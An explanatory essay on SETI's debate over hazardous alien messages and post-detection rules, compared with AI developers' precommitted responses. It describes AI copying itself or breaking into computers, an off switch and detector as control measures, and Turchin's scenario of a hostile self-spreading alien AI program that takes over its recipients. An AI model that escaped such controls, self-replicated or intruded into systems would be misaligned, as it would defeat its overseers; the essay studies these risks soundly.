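# SETI's hazardous-message debate and post-detection protocols as a precedent for AI

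## What SETI is, and why its rules are compared with AI's

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find evidence of technology beyond Earth by observation alone. Astronomers have pursued it since about 1960, mostly with radio telescopes. For decades they have also argued about what success would bring. Some have asked whether a message from space could harm those who receive, decode or act on it, much as a computer virus harms the machine that runs it. Others have worked on whom the finders should tell, how they should check the find, and whether anyone may answer. SETI researchers have had written rules on these practical questions since 1989. People who work on artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because AI developers have begun to promise in advance what they will do if a system turns out to be dangerous.

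### What the searchers look for

SETI searches for technosignatures. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026), in its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, defines these as observable evidence of technology built or used by extraterrestrial beings. Narrowband radio signals, laser light, waste heat from energy use on an enormous scale and physical artefacts would all qualify. Microbes and unidentified objects in Earth's atmosphere would not.

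Most radio searches look for a signal confined to a very narrow band of frequencies. Natural sources tend to spread their radio emission widely, while engineers often concentrate a transmitter's power (Starr, 2026, *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*). Searchers also want the frequency to drift, because a transmitter on a spinning, orbiting planet moves relative to the telescope, and the Doppler effect shifts its frequency slightly from minute to minute. Satellites, aircraft and even microwave ovens also emit radio noise, and some of it looks just like a narrow, drifting signal from another planet.

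A candidate is an observation that might be a technosignature but that nobody has yet confirmed or attributed to another cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations*, show how candidates arise and are ruled out. They reanalysed recordings of 33 planetary systems made in 2021 by FAST, a Chinese radio telescope 500 metres across. FAST observes through 19 beams at once. The central beam follows the target star, and the other 18 help identify interference from Earth, which usually enters several beams, whereas a distant transmitter should appear in only one. The team's software picked out 139,127 detections and grouped them into 6,402 events. Removing events that also appeared in a neighbouring beam left 803 candidates. The team inspected these by eye and kept two, one of which earlier work had already attributed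 to interference.

The other came from the direction of K2-155, a red dwarf about 238 light-years away with a planet near its habitable zone. The signal was narrow, drifted at a believable rate, and appeared only in the target beam. But it was strong in one of the two polarizations FAST records and absent from the other, a common symptom of local interference or an instrument fault. Features with the same imbalance appeared near the same frequency when the telescope observed three other stars that day. Li and colleagues think a human or instrumental origin is more plausible than an extraterrestrial one, but they could not identify the source, so they keep the signal on file as a low-priority candidate.

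Odd signals are now easy to find, and most of the work goes into checking them. SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to analyse 14 years of recordings from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, produced 12 billion detections. The team cut these to about a million candidates and then to 100 that deserved a second look, EarthSky reports. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, tested what their methods would catch and miss by running them on artificial signals made to resemble those from a persistent alien transmitter.

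No check has ever ended in a confirmed detection. Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX*, reviews the close calls and finds no definitive evidence among them. Mogensen (2026), in *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*, reported that a search of that comet also found none. So only false alarms have ever tested SETI's rules. They provide some evidence of how astronomers behave while a candidate is still in doubt, but very little evidence of how astronomers or anyone else would behave after a real discovery.

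### Detecting, decoding and sending

Detecting a signal means establishing that somebody made it, while decoding it means working out what it says. A signal can be detected even if it contains nothing to decode. On 15 August 1977, the Ohio State Radio Observatory picked up the best-known candidate, a narrowband signal that lasted 72 seconds at the frequency of neutral hydrogen. Jerry Ehman, a volunteer astronomer, saw it on the printout and wrote "WOW!" in the margin. The observatory looked for the Wow! signal again over the next 22 years and never found it. Williams still ranks it as the strongest candidate but notes that it lacked modulation, the variation by which a radio signal carries information, so the record contains no message to decode even if a civilization sent it.

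The tone from K2-155 was unmodulated too. Search data are poorly suited to finding messages anyway. FAST, for example, logged its 2021 observations in ten-second steps, which would smooth over any faster changes in a signal. A bare tone has no content that could hurt anybody, so astronomers could confirm and announce a detection long before the question of dangerous content came up.

Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) is a separate activity from SETI. It means deliberately transmitting to possible civilizations before anyone has detected one, whereas a reply answers a signal that astronomers have already confirmed. The 2026 Declaration asks SETI researchers not to reply until international consultations are complete, and a footnote excludes METI as a separate subject.

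### Why decide beforehand

Astronomers have reason to agree on rules before a signal arrives, because the person who finds one may be in a poor state to judge it. Cooper and Hanks (2025), in *New SETI Protocols*, describe an astronomer who alone holds news that could transform society and is already wondering which actor will play the part in the film. Someone in that position has strong incentives to see the pattern they hope for and to announce it before a rival does. Experienced SETI scientists guard against this by trying to rule out the alien explanation, and they take it seriously only if they can't. But the finder may not have that experience. Michael Garrett, the radio astronomer who chairs the Academy's SETI committee, told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that the discovery is more likely to be made by someone looking for something else.

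Researchers would also have little time to think before the news spread. In 1997 the press heard about a possible signal within 24 hours, before astronomers had traced it to a spacecraft. Garrett says that even small groups find it hard to keep such news secret. When it announced the new rules, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) also raised concerns about deepfakes, automated misinformation and harassment of researchers.

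Astronomers can retract a false announcement, with some damage to their reputations and to public trust, but nobody can call back a radio transmission. One person with a suitable transmitter could send a reply, and everybody else would have to accept the consequences. That is probably why every revision of the Declaration has kept the rule against replying before consultation.

Self-interest is also part of the motive, since drafting rules early lets the profession write its own. Garrett told Cooper and Hanks that many groups with no background in SETI were now discussing how to handle a detection, and that the committee did not want outsiders telling it how to work. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the original Declaration as a voluntary framework, and Garrett concedes that the committee has no means of enforcing any of it.

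### The four parts of a precommitted response

A precommitted response is an action that someone promises to take if a stated event occurs. Its four parts are a trigger, a verifier, an action and a person bound by the promise. Suppose an observatory's director signs the following rule. If a narrowband signal returns from the same point in the sky on three separate nights, and a second observatory under different management also records it, the director will publish the raw data within ten days and keep the site's transmitter off until an international body has decided whether to reply.

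The trigger is the signal's return on three nights. Anyone can check that against the log, whereas a trigger such as "a promising signal" would leave the staff arguing over whether the rule applied. The verifier is the second observatory, whose staff have no share in the discovery and so less reason to want it to be true. The action is to publish within ten days and keep the transmitter off, and both are specific enough for an outsider to notice a breach. The only person bound is the director, so a student who posts the star's coordinates online breaks no promise, and neither does a stranger who transmits from a dish in another country.

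In AI, an anomalous capability would trigger such a promise. This is an ability that an AI system's developers did not expect, or one that crosses a line they had marked as dangerous. An ability can meet one condition without the other. For example, a system may unexpectedly develop a harmless skill, or it may become able to break into other computers when its developers predicted it would.

### How the comparison entered writing about AI

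The alien comparison entered the AI debate as a complaint about lack of preparation. On 1 May 2014, the British newspaper *The Independent* ran *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, an article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. It was written by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that machines with superhuman intelligence might repeatedly improve their own design, and that in the long run the question is whether anyone can control them at all.

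Then they asked the reader to imagine that a superior alien civilization sends word it will arrive in a few decades. They wrote that we probably wouldn't just answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but that the world was doing more or less that about AI. Their evidence was that little serious research on the problem was being done outside non-profit institutes, of which they named four. One of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, lists the article under the title *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.

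Russell reworked the scene in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Henshall's profile of Russell in *Time* retells it, the aliens send an email: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." They get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. The message goes unopened, whereas in the 2014 version somebody had read it and given a foolish answer. Russell revised the joke again after March 2023, when he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and governments began to take notice. At that point, he said, "humanity returned to the office." He still thought general-purpose AI was more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

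The thought experiment rests on the premise that an event which could be the best or the worst in human history deserves some preparation, even decades ahead. A reader can accept this without believing that AI will be hostile or will think as an alien might. The dates in the messages are not forecasts. Russell writes in his book that the arrival of superintelligent AI is "inherently unpredictable", in a passage quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. The message that Hawking and colleagues imagined is a plain announcement, so any danger comes from its senders rather than its content.

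Nor did they mention SETI or its rules, though these would have helped them. By 2014, astronomers had had an agreed procedure for receiving a signal for 25 years. This gives only slight support to the guess that humanity would do better than leave the lights on, because the procedure covers checking, announcing and answering a signal, but not preparing for visitors.

Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, put aliens and AI side by side for a different reason. Hawking had warned in 2010 that a more advanced civilization would probably destroy us, and in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Livio observed that these warnings, if taken seriously, could imply that we should neither search for aliens nor build full AI. But a decision not to build an AI system keeps it from existing, while ending the search would leave any aliens where they were.

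Russell has since made much the same point against his own field. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he called it a "conceptual trap" to treat AI systems as given and then try to make them safe. Researchers who do this are like people trying to make an alien spaceship harmless after it has landed. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, and to prove before release that they will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. As a backup, he suggests a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch.

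The backup is close to a precommitted response. Crossing a red line is the trigger, the detector is the verifier, and switching the system off is the action. Russell does not say who must switch it off, but he puts the burden of proof on developers, so they are the obvious people to bind. SETI researchers have no equivalent of the off switch, because the sender is out of reach. They can promise to check a signal, publish it and hold back a reply, but those promises concern only people on Earth.

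## The alien computer virus: Carrigan's warning and Leech's calculation

None of these promises covers what a message might do to the computers that receive it. Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, thought that was a mistake. In 2003 he told Space.com, in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, that SETI's agreed protocol was mainly a way to avoid bad publicity from a premature announcement. He wanted researchers to develop, before any signal arrived, a way to decontaminate a message, which means making it safe to read by filtering, isolating or altering it.

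### A quarantine for signals

Carrigan first presented the idea at a bioastronomy conference in 2002, and it appeared in the proceedings as *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004). Scientists already accepted a remote possibility that something living could come back from space and contaminate the Earth, and he argued that a signal might similarly carry harmful information. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he called for a process like the one NASA used for the first Moon rocks in 1969.

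The quarantine of the Moon rocks is a good precedent for taking an unlikely danger seriously, but a poor one for containing it. Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, studied the Apollo 11 quarantine and concluded that if the astronauts had brought microbes home, "they would likely have escaped", as CTV News reported. Scoles quotes him in *Cosmic luck* as saying that the quarantine seemed to succeed "only because it was not needed". A radio signal would be harder to contain, because NASA had all the rocks, while a signal reaches half the planet at once and a laboratory that isolates its own copy can't contain the others.

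Carrigan's immediate worry was SETI@home. The project began in May 1999 and had about a million active participants at its peak (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *SETI@home: Data Acquisition and Front-End Processing*). Its staff in Berkeley cut the telescope's recordings into 107-second pieces and sent them over the internet to volunteers' computers. Carrigan thought this put the Earth's security at risk, because nobody checked the signals first. He asked the project to add a quarantine that would trap a damaging signal before it reached the internet (Sample, 2005, *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*).

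According to Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, programmers objected that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that programming languages are human inventions that no outsider could guess. Carrigan had anticipated a similar objection. In the 2004 paper, he noted that some people thought the peculiarities of our computers made "an impenetrable firewall", and he suggested ways to test whether they did.

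His second paper, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2006, put more weight on how much a sender could transmit. The Centauri Dreams blog post *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) gives his estimates. A desktop operating system took up about 1 gigabyte, the useful information in the human genome about 0.05 gigabytes, and an education through graduate school 1 to 10 gigabytes. At 10 kilobytes a second, a rate he considered feasible between stars, a gigabyte takes about 28 hours to receive. He concluded that the size of a message could easily hide what its sender meant it to do. He worried much less about a message of under 100 kilobytes repeated every ten seconds or so.

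Nobody can read through gigabytes of unfamiliar code and be sure what it does, so the argument from size is sound on that point. But it doesn't address the programmers' objection, because a program too long to understand may still be unable to run on any machine that receives it. People could decide to run it, but that is a separate danger.

### Leech's calculation

The security writer Bruce Schneier dismissed Carrigan's scenario in *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* (2005) as the most bizarre movie-plot threat to date. Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, later tried to work out numerically whether a signal could infect a computer unaided, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*. He had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and belonged to the SETI League, a group of mostly amateur searchers.

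Leech accepts all of Carrigan's radio engineering. Both sides have an antenna the size of Arecibo's, and the channel carries 100 kilobits a second, which he rounds to 10 kilobytes. The astronomers track the source perfectly and record every bit. To help the attacker further, Leech assumes the aliens have guessed that we use binary logic, eight-bit bytes and 32-bit memory addresses, none of which was inevitable.

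He considers an attack through a buffer overflow, the flaw hackers exploited most often at the time. A program that takes in outside data sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, to hold them. If the data are longer than the buffer and the programmer forgot to check their length, the excess overwrites adjacent memory. That memory often holds a return address, which marks where the computer should resume after finishing its current task. An attacker who replaces this address with the right number can make the computer resume inside the attacker's data and treat them as instructions. So the separation between data and programs, which was the programmers' first objection to Carrigan, does not fully protect the computer.

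To do this blind, the sender must first overwrite the return address. Its position relative to the buffer depends on the program, the machine and the software that translated the program into machine code. Leech allows for 10⁸ possible layouts. Each attempt uses 256 to 4,096 bytes, which take roughly 0.025 to 0.4 seconds to transmit, so trying every layout once would take from one month to 18 months.

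The sender must also write the correct number there. Leech assumes 64 possible starting points for the relevant region of memory, each uncertain by about 10⁷ addresses, and rounds the product up to 10⁹. Some operating systems move the starting point every time a program runs, partly to make attacks like this one harder.

Both guesses have to be right in the same attempt, so their probabilities multiply to one in 10¹⁷. At 0.0256 seconds each, 10¹⁷ attempts would take about 81 million years, which agrees with Leech's figure of 80 million. Leech doesn't mention that this figure assumes the shortest message. With the longest, sending would take 1.3 billion years. He says the sender would succeed in half the full sending time on average, but that assumes the astronomers never update their software.

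All this work only makes the computer start executing the sender's data. The data must also be a working program for a processor whose instructions the sender has never seen. Leech estimates that a program needs about 400 bytes to wipe a disk and 800 to also spread to other machines. He guesses that 10⁸ of all possible 400-byte sequences would wipe a disk and that 10⁹ of the 800-byte sequences would both wipe it and spread.

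Leech makes an arithmetic error here. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁶³, sequences of 400 bytes, and about 10¹⁹²⁷ sequences of 800 bytes. Leech gives 10⁹⁸⁰ and 10²⁰⁰⁰.

| Quantity | Leech | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Possible 400-byte sequences | 10⁹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁶³ |
| Attempts per destructive program, if 10⁸ exist | 10⁹⁷² | 10⁹⁵⁵ |
| Possible 800-byte sequences | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁹²⁷ |
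| Attempts per program that also spreads, if 10⁹ exist | 10¹⁹⁹¹ | 10¹⁹¹⁸ |
| Attempts for the whole attack | 10²⁰⁰⁸ | 10¹⁹³⁵ |

Leech's guess of 10⁹ working programs is off by much more than his exponents are. He mentions Slammer, a worm that spread between computers with only 376 bytes of code. If 376 bytes are enough, the other 424 can contain anything, which already gives about 10¹⁰²¹ working sequences of 800 bytes. Even so, the chance of hitting one at random is only about one in 10⁹⁰⁵. His conclusion therefore holds despite an error of a thousand orders of magnitude in one of its inputs, and it would also hold if the first 10¹⁷ were far too pessimistic.

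Leech doesn't put a number on the last obstacle, the network. A worm has to use the protocols by which computers exchange data, and he names eleven sets of them that people used before most of the world settled on the internet's. He calls it nearly certain that SETI doesn't need to defend against viruses from space, and he finds a large asteroid impact far more worrying.

### A stranger with no reply

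The calculation depends on the assumptions that the sender knows nothing specific about our computers and that communication is one-way, so the sender never learns whether an attempt came close to working.

The estimate depends heavily on the second premise. If the sender could confirm the right layout before starting on the address, the attempts would add up instead of multiplying. The total would be 10⁸ for the layout plus 10⁹ for the address, or about 1.1 billion. At Leech's rate, that would take eleven months of transmission instead of 80 million years. Leech notes that researchers on Earth had studied ways of attacking a program without seeing its code, but these relied on the target's responses. Over interstellar distances, each response would take years to arrive.

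Hackers on Earth rarely have to guess how a program works, because they can read its source code or take apart a copy. Leech was amused that the aliens' ignorance defeats them so thoroughly, since security specialists, himself included, usually have little respect for "security through obscurity", or relying on an attacker not knowing how a system works. Obscurity is almost perfect protection against an attacker who knows nothing about the system, but it offers none against an insider, and an AI system running on the machine might be one.

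Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, argued in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018) that a civilization more than 40 light-years away could not know we have personal computers, and that one more than 80 light-years away could not know we have computers at all. He counted only the time our signals take to reach them. An attack would also have to travel back to Earth, so for one arriving in 2018 the distances halve to 20 and 40 light-years.

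Carrigan's estimate needs the same correction. In 2003 he pointed out that about 400 stars lay within 50 light-years, near enough to have picked up our early broadcasts and replied. But a reply from 50 light-years away would take another 50 years to reach us. Only stars within 25 light-years could have got an answer here by 2003, and if the stars are spread evenly, that is about 50 of the 400.

A sender unfamiliar with our computers could try to write a virus that works on any machine. In *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, told io9 that viruses do their damage by being specialised, and that more general ones are less efficient. An alien virus would have to be "general to a fantastic degree". Ćirković still took the danger more seriously than most of his colleagues did.

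### Does the message survive the telescope?

Another reason Shostak was not worried was that SETI receivers average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which would erase any rapid variation that carried a message. In 2003 he compared this to "a microbe filter", and in 2018 he wrote that it would turn a message into "digital goo". He is right about many radio searches. FAST, for example, logged its observations in ten-second steps. He made an exception for optical SETI, which looks for flashes of laser light and could quite easily record a long string of ones and zeros.

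SETI@home, the project Carrigan was worried about, is another exception. Most radio searches process their data at the telescope. SETI@home recorded the waveform itself and sent it out before any averaging, so that volunteers' computers could search it at many resolutions. It also kept about a petabyte of the raw recordings. A strong enough message at the right frequency could therefore have reached people's homes with at least part of its content intact.

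However, it would have arrived in pieces. Before sending out any data, the project divided its frequency band into 256 strips, each just under 10 kilohertz wide. A simple transmission at Leech's 100 kilobits a second would occupy about 100 kilohertz, so it would have been split across about ten files, perhaps on ten different computers.

The fixed size of those files was probably a better safeguard than any averaging. Each held 2²⁰ samples whatever the telescope picked up, so a sender could affect the values in a file but not its length, and an overflow depends on length. A strong signal could make the program report more detections than usual, but by default it stopped at 30. When the team removed that limit to test the program on a recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, it logged 1,058,290 detections.

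Other searches may have been less careful. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in Berkeley's SETI group, told io9 that the group's software takes in data from unknown sources without the rigorous checks a security-minded programmer would apply to an internet application. The software never decodes the data or runs them as instructions, but he could imagine a sender who knew the group's programs and computers very well causing an overflow. He called the chance extraordinarily low and pointed out that anyone who knew that much would do better to attack satellite ground stations or mobile phones.

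Leech and Siemion do not really disagree, because Siemion's scenario drops Leech's first premise and keeps the second. Leech shows that a blind attack is hopeless, and Siemion concedes that the attacker's blindness is a large part of the protection. Garrett told Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, that the draft of SETI's new principles did not expressly address harmful signals, although its instructions on storing data safely might reduce the risk indirectly.

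### The real overflow in SETI@home

SETI@home did have a buffer overflow, which Berend-Jan Wever, a 26-year-old student of information technology in the Netherlands, discovered in December 2002. At the time, the project was assuring volunteers on its website that the program was "much safer than the browser you're running right now". In *Seti@home information leakage and remote compromise*, Wever (2003) says he wrote to the team on 31 December and again on 7 January, and that the team confirmed the problem on 21 January, after his third attempt. By early April he had seen no repaired version, and he published his findings with a working demonstration.

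The next day the CERT Coordination Center warned in *SETI@home client vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2003) that an attacker might be able to run any code on a volunteer's machine. By then the project had an updated program that fixed the flaw. SETI@home had more than four million registered users, over half a million of them active. Wever presumed that every version of the program was vulnerable.

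Carrigan was therefore right that SETI had put software with a serious weakness on a very large number of computers. But the weakness was in how the program handled replies from the project's server, not in how it analysed data from the sky. An attacker had to impersonate the server to exploit it, as FreeBSD's *seti@home remotely exploitable buffer overflow* (2004) explains, and a distant transmitter cannot do that. Wever also had the two advantages that Leech's aliens lack: he could obtain the program and see the result of each attempt. With these, the work took him days or weeks. He dated his first finding, an information leak, to 5 December and the overflow to 14 December.

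He reported signs of a similar flaw in the main server at Berkeley but did not try to exploit it. He warned that anyone who succeeded could have used the server to attack every volunteer's computer. SETI@home had to deal with cheating on a smaller scale, by volunteers who tampered with their results to claim credit for work their computers had not done. It therefore gave each job to two machines and accepted the answer only if the two results matched.

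## The message that asks to be built: Turchin's alien AI

Leech's aliens fail because they have to guess how an unfamiliar computer works. Senders could avoid this guesswork by describing a computer and a program in their message, and giving people on Earth some reason to build the machine and switch it on. Carrigan mentioned such bait in his 2006 paper, though he still thought a virus might infect our computers unaided. Turchin finds the unaided virus implausible but thinks human help would be easy to get.

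### From *A for Andromeda* to *Mind Children*

The idea comes from *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 British television serial and later a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot. In the story, astronomers receive the plans for a computer and a program to run on it. The finished machine works out a genetic code, which scientists use to grow a young woman. She and the machine then develop advanced technology for the military. People suspect the senders' motives early on, but they go ahead because they want the technology. The main characters destroy the machine once they see that it is hostile.

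Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave the senders a clearer motive in his book *Mind Children* (1988). His alien program promises its new owner great opportunities, makes millions of copies of itself, and finally uses the whole planet to transmit itself to other victims. He also imagined a message that needs no computer. As Turchin retells it in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, the message is an order to rebroadcast it in ten thousand directions, ending with "Or else." Like a chain letter, it would spread even if only a few readers obeyed, whether or not the threat was real.

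Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who studies risks to human survival, wrote that draft about ten years before the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published the final version, *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI* (2018).

### How the message would work

Turchin gives the message five parts: a beacon, a language lesson, some bait, the plans for a simple computer, and a program. Only the program is essential. The other parts are there to get people to notice, understand and run it.

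The beacon might be a star that the senders have surrounded with huge structures, so that its light varies in a way that natural causes can't explain. Astronomers would study the area and find a weaker radio source nearby, carrying a long string of ones and zeros. Turchin points out that astronomers have already checked one star, KIC 8462852, for radio signals because it dimmed strangely. At the 100 bits a second he suggests, the source would deliver about 0.4 gigabytes a year, and it would repeat the whole message so that listeners could correct errors.

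The language lesson begins with pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a fixed pattern marking the end of each line. Anyone who has built a radio receiver knows what its components look like, so the senders can show a picture of each component beside its symbol and then use the symbols to draw a circuit diagram.

The diagram shows a very simple computer, such as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. It needs only six commands and a few dozen logic elements. Given enough time and memory, it can compute anything a modern computer can, and nobody would have to build it, because a laptop can simulate it. Because Turchin's aliens define the processor themselves, they don't have to guess a working program for one they have never seen, as Leech's aliens did. Most of Leech's enormous numbers therefore no longer apply.

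Turchin is too confident that scientists would recognise the pictures. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, recall that the designers of the 1974 Arecibo message, a broadcast to a distant star cluster, wanted any intelligent reader to understand it. Most experts now think it is too obscure even for other humans. We also have not translated what dolphins say, although they are our relatives and we can study them closely.

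In a small experiment in the comments under Turchin's draft, one reader posted an unexplained arithmetic lesson written only in spaces and the digits 1, 2 and 3. Another worked out enough of it to find two copying errors. So a message can teach some mathematics without any explanation, at least when both teacher and pupil are human. Conveying a long program that runs without a single misunderstood command is much harder, though a sender with plenty of time could build in checks.

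Turchin's final paper describes four kinds of bait. The senders might offer a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems, or promise the reader power over everyone else on Earth. They might warn of an enemy and invite us to join an alliance against it, or offer a connection to a galactic internet that requires a new computer. He concedes that any of these offers could be honest. He also thinks bait may be unnecessary, because if tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would run it out of curiosity.

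### A race among the recipients

In Turchin's scenario, the world learns that a message is arriving from the Andromeda galaxy and that one country is already decoding it. Other countries rush to point telescopes at the same spot, for fear of missing a strategic advantage. They can't tell whether the first country has run the program it contains. If that country swears it hasn't and begs them not to, they may conclude that it has gained something and wants to keep it. Each government then has a reason to run the program before its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

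Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan made a related argument in 2020. They feared that states would fight for a monopoly on contact with aliens, and recommended that observatories protect themselves like nuclear power plants. Wright and colleagues reply that no state could keep such a monopoly. A search telescope is expensive because it must cover many frequencies and much of the sky, but once a signal's position and frequency are public, receiving it takes only a narrowband receiver and a dish that follows one point. Wright and colleagues put the cost of this equipment at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, depending on the signal, and note that many existing satellite dishes would do.

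They also doubt that a message would much help whoever received it first. Medieval scholars could not have used a textbook on nuclear weapons design, because they lacked the necessary physics and industry.

These are good arguments against a monopoly, but they don't offer much reassurance about Turchin's scenario. If receiving a message is cheap, more people can do it, which makes it more likely that one of them runs the program. Unlike a textbook, a program can work for people who don't understand it. Wright and colleagues list advanced AI among the few fields where we may already know enough for a message to give its recipients a lasting advantage. They recommend sharing data openly, because secrecy itself could convince governments that there was something worth seizing.

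### Ten million to one

Turchin argues that if somebody ran the first program to arrive, it would probably be harmful, because hostile messages would far outnumber friendly ones. Humanity spends less than a million dollars on METI, which he puts at a hundred-millionth of its resources, and he assumes that more advanced civilizations spend a similar share. An infected civilization, one that a hostile program has taken over, would instead spend a large share of its resources on sending messages, as organisms do on reproduction. If that share is a tenth, the infected civilization sends 0.1 ÷ 0.00000001, or ten million, times as much as a healthy one.

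One infected civilization among ten million healthy ones would therefore send half of all the signals, so the first message we found would have a 50% chance of being hostile. That chance rises to 91% with one infected civilization among a million healthy ones, and falls to 1% with one among a billion.

The figure of ten million is very uncertain. Turchin's draft had one million, because he started from what Earth spends on listening rather than on sending. The figure also depends on what healthy civilizations spend on average, which a few generous ones could raise greatly. If one in ten thousand spent a tenth of its resources on greetings or free advice, the average would rise a thousandfold and the ratio would drop to ten thousand to one. The mix of civilizations that gave even odds would then favour a friendly message by a thousand to one.

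Turchin's best reply is that hostile messages multiply, since every victim becomes a new transmitter. He estimates that there has been time for 50 rounds of copying if civilizations lie 100 million light-years apart and the first appeared five billion years ago. But every round requires a victim that has radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own, and Turchin expects that stage to last only a few decades. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised this objection in a comment on the draft. A self-copying probe could use any of the billions of dead planets that radio waves pass without effect.

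The final paper adds a condition that makes the attack even less likely. Signals are the better way to spread only if most young civilizations die out before they become powerful. If most survived and grew powerful, they would be close enough together to reach one another physically. Finding such a message would therefore be evidence that civilizations like ours seldom last.

Turchin counts signals by the resources their senders put into them, but astronomers' ability to detect a signal depends on how bright it appears. Kipping (2025) works out the difference in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*. The distance at which a telescope can detect a source grows with the square root of the source's power, so the volume of space it can search grows with the power raised to 1.5. If an infected civilization put its ten million times greater resources into a single transmitter, we could detect it in a volume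 about 32 billion times larger. Turchin's ratio would then be about 3,000 times too low. Within a thin disc such as our Galaxy, however, the area searched grows only in proportion to power, so his figure needs no correction.

Kipping expects the first civilization we detect to be unusually loud and perhaps near its end. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, but fewer than 1% of all stars are, and he thinks the same bias will apply to aliens. A loud civilization need not be malicious, since one in the middle of a nuclear war would be loud too. So there is good reason to expect the first sender to be atypical, but much less reason to expect it to be hostile.

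*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that selection may also work the other way, with evolution favouring inconspicuous civilizations, which would help explain why we see none. This doesn't directly contradict Turchin, since the few we could hear might still be the dangerous ones. But if something destroys civilizations that draw attention to themselves, infected ones should be among its first victims.

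### What the silence rules out

Searches so far have done little to rule out modest transmitters. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) could typically detect a steady transmitter only above 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 80 times the power of a civilization that uses energy on a planetary scale. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a detectable transmitter that always points our way. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025), which also counts the background stars in a telescope's view, puts the limit at about one in 100,000 within some 8,000 light-years, for transmitters of at least 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. Applied to a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars, that limit would still allow a million such transmitters.

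An infected civilization should be far easier to find, because Turchin expects it to turn the matter of its solar system into a transmitter. A tenth of the Sun's output is about 760 million times the power in that last limit. A telescope of the same sensitivity could detect it from more than 200 million light-years away, if it were pointed at the right spot and tuned to the right frequency. Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, searched for broadcasters with power comparable to a whole galaxy's and found that fewer than about one large galaxy in a million can contain them.

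The surveys have covered only a small part of the sky at any one frequency, so they can't rule out every infected civilization. They still count against the argument from selection, because the huge output that would make hostile senders the most likely to be found should also have made them easy to find by now.

### Would the aliens arrive first?

One reader of Turchin's draft objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would already be spreading at nearly the speed of light, so its probes would be the first sign of it. Turchin answered that probes would have trouble slowing down at their destination, and assumed they would travel at 80% of the speed of light. They would then reach only about half the volume of space that signals reach in the same time, so he estimated that signals are twice as effective for conquering space.

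The AI researcher Matthew Barnett worked through this disagreement in 2022, starting from a model by Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. To explain why humanity appeared so early in the life of the universe, they suggest that "loud" aliens will later fill most of it and prevent newcomers from evolving. They estimate that such aliens already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. The model implies that we don't see these aliens because they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does.

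If a civilization starts broadcasting and expanding at the same time, its signals fill a sphere that grows at the speed of light, and its settlements fill a smaller sphere inside it. If the civilization expands at 0.9 of light speed, the inner sphere has 0.9 times the radius and 0.9³, or 0.729, times the volume of the outer one. The signals have reached the remaining 27.1% of the volume, but the settlements have not (Barnett's text gives 28.1%). Only in that region could anyone receive a message before the senders arrived.

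| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Volume already settled | Volume reached only by signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

These are shares of one civilization's sphere. The chance that Earth lies in such an outer shell also depends on how many expanding civilizations there are.

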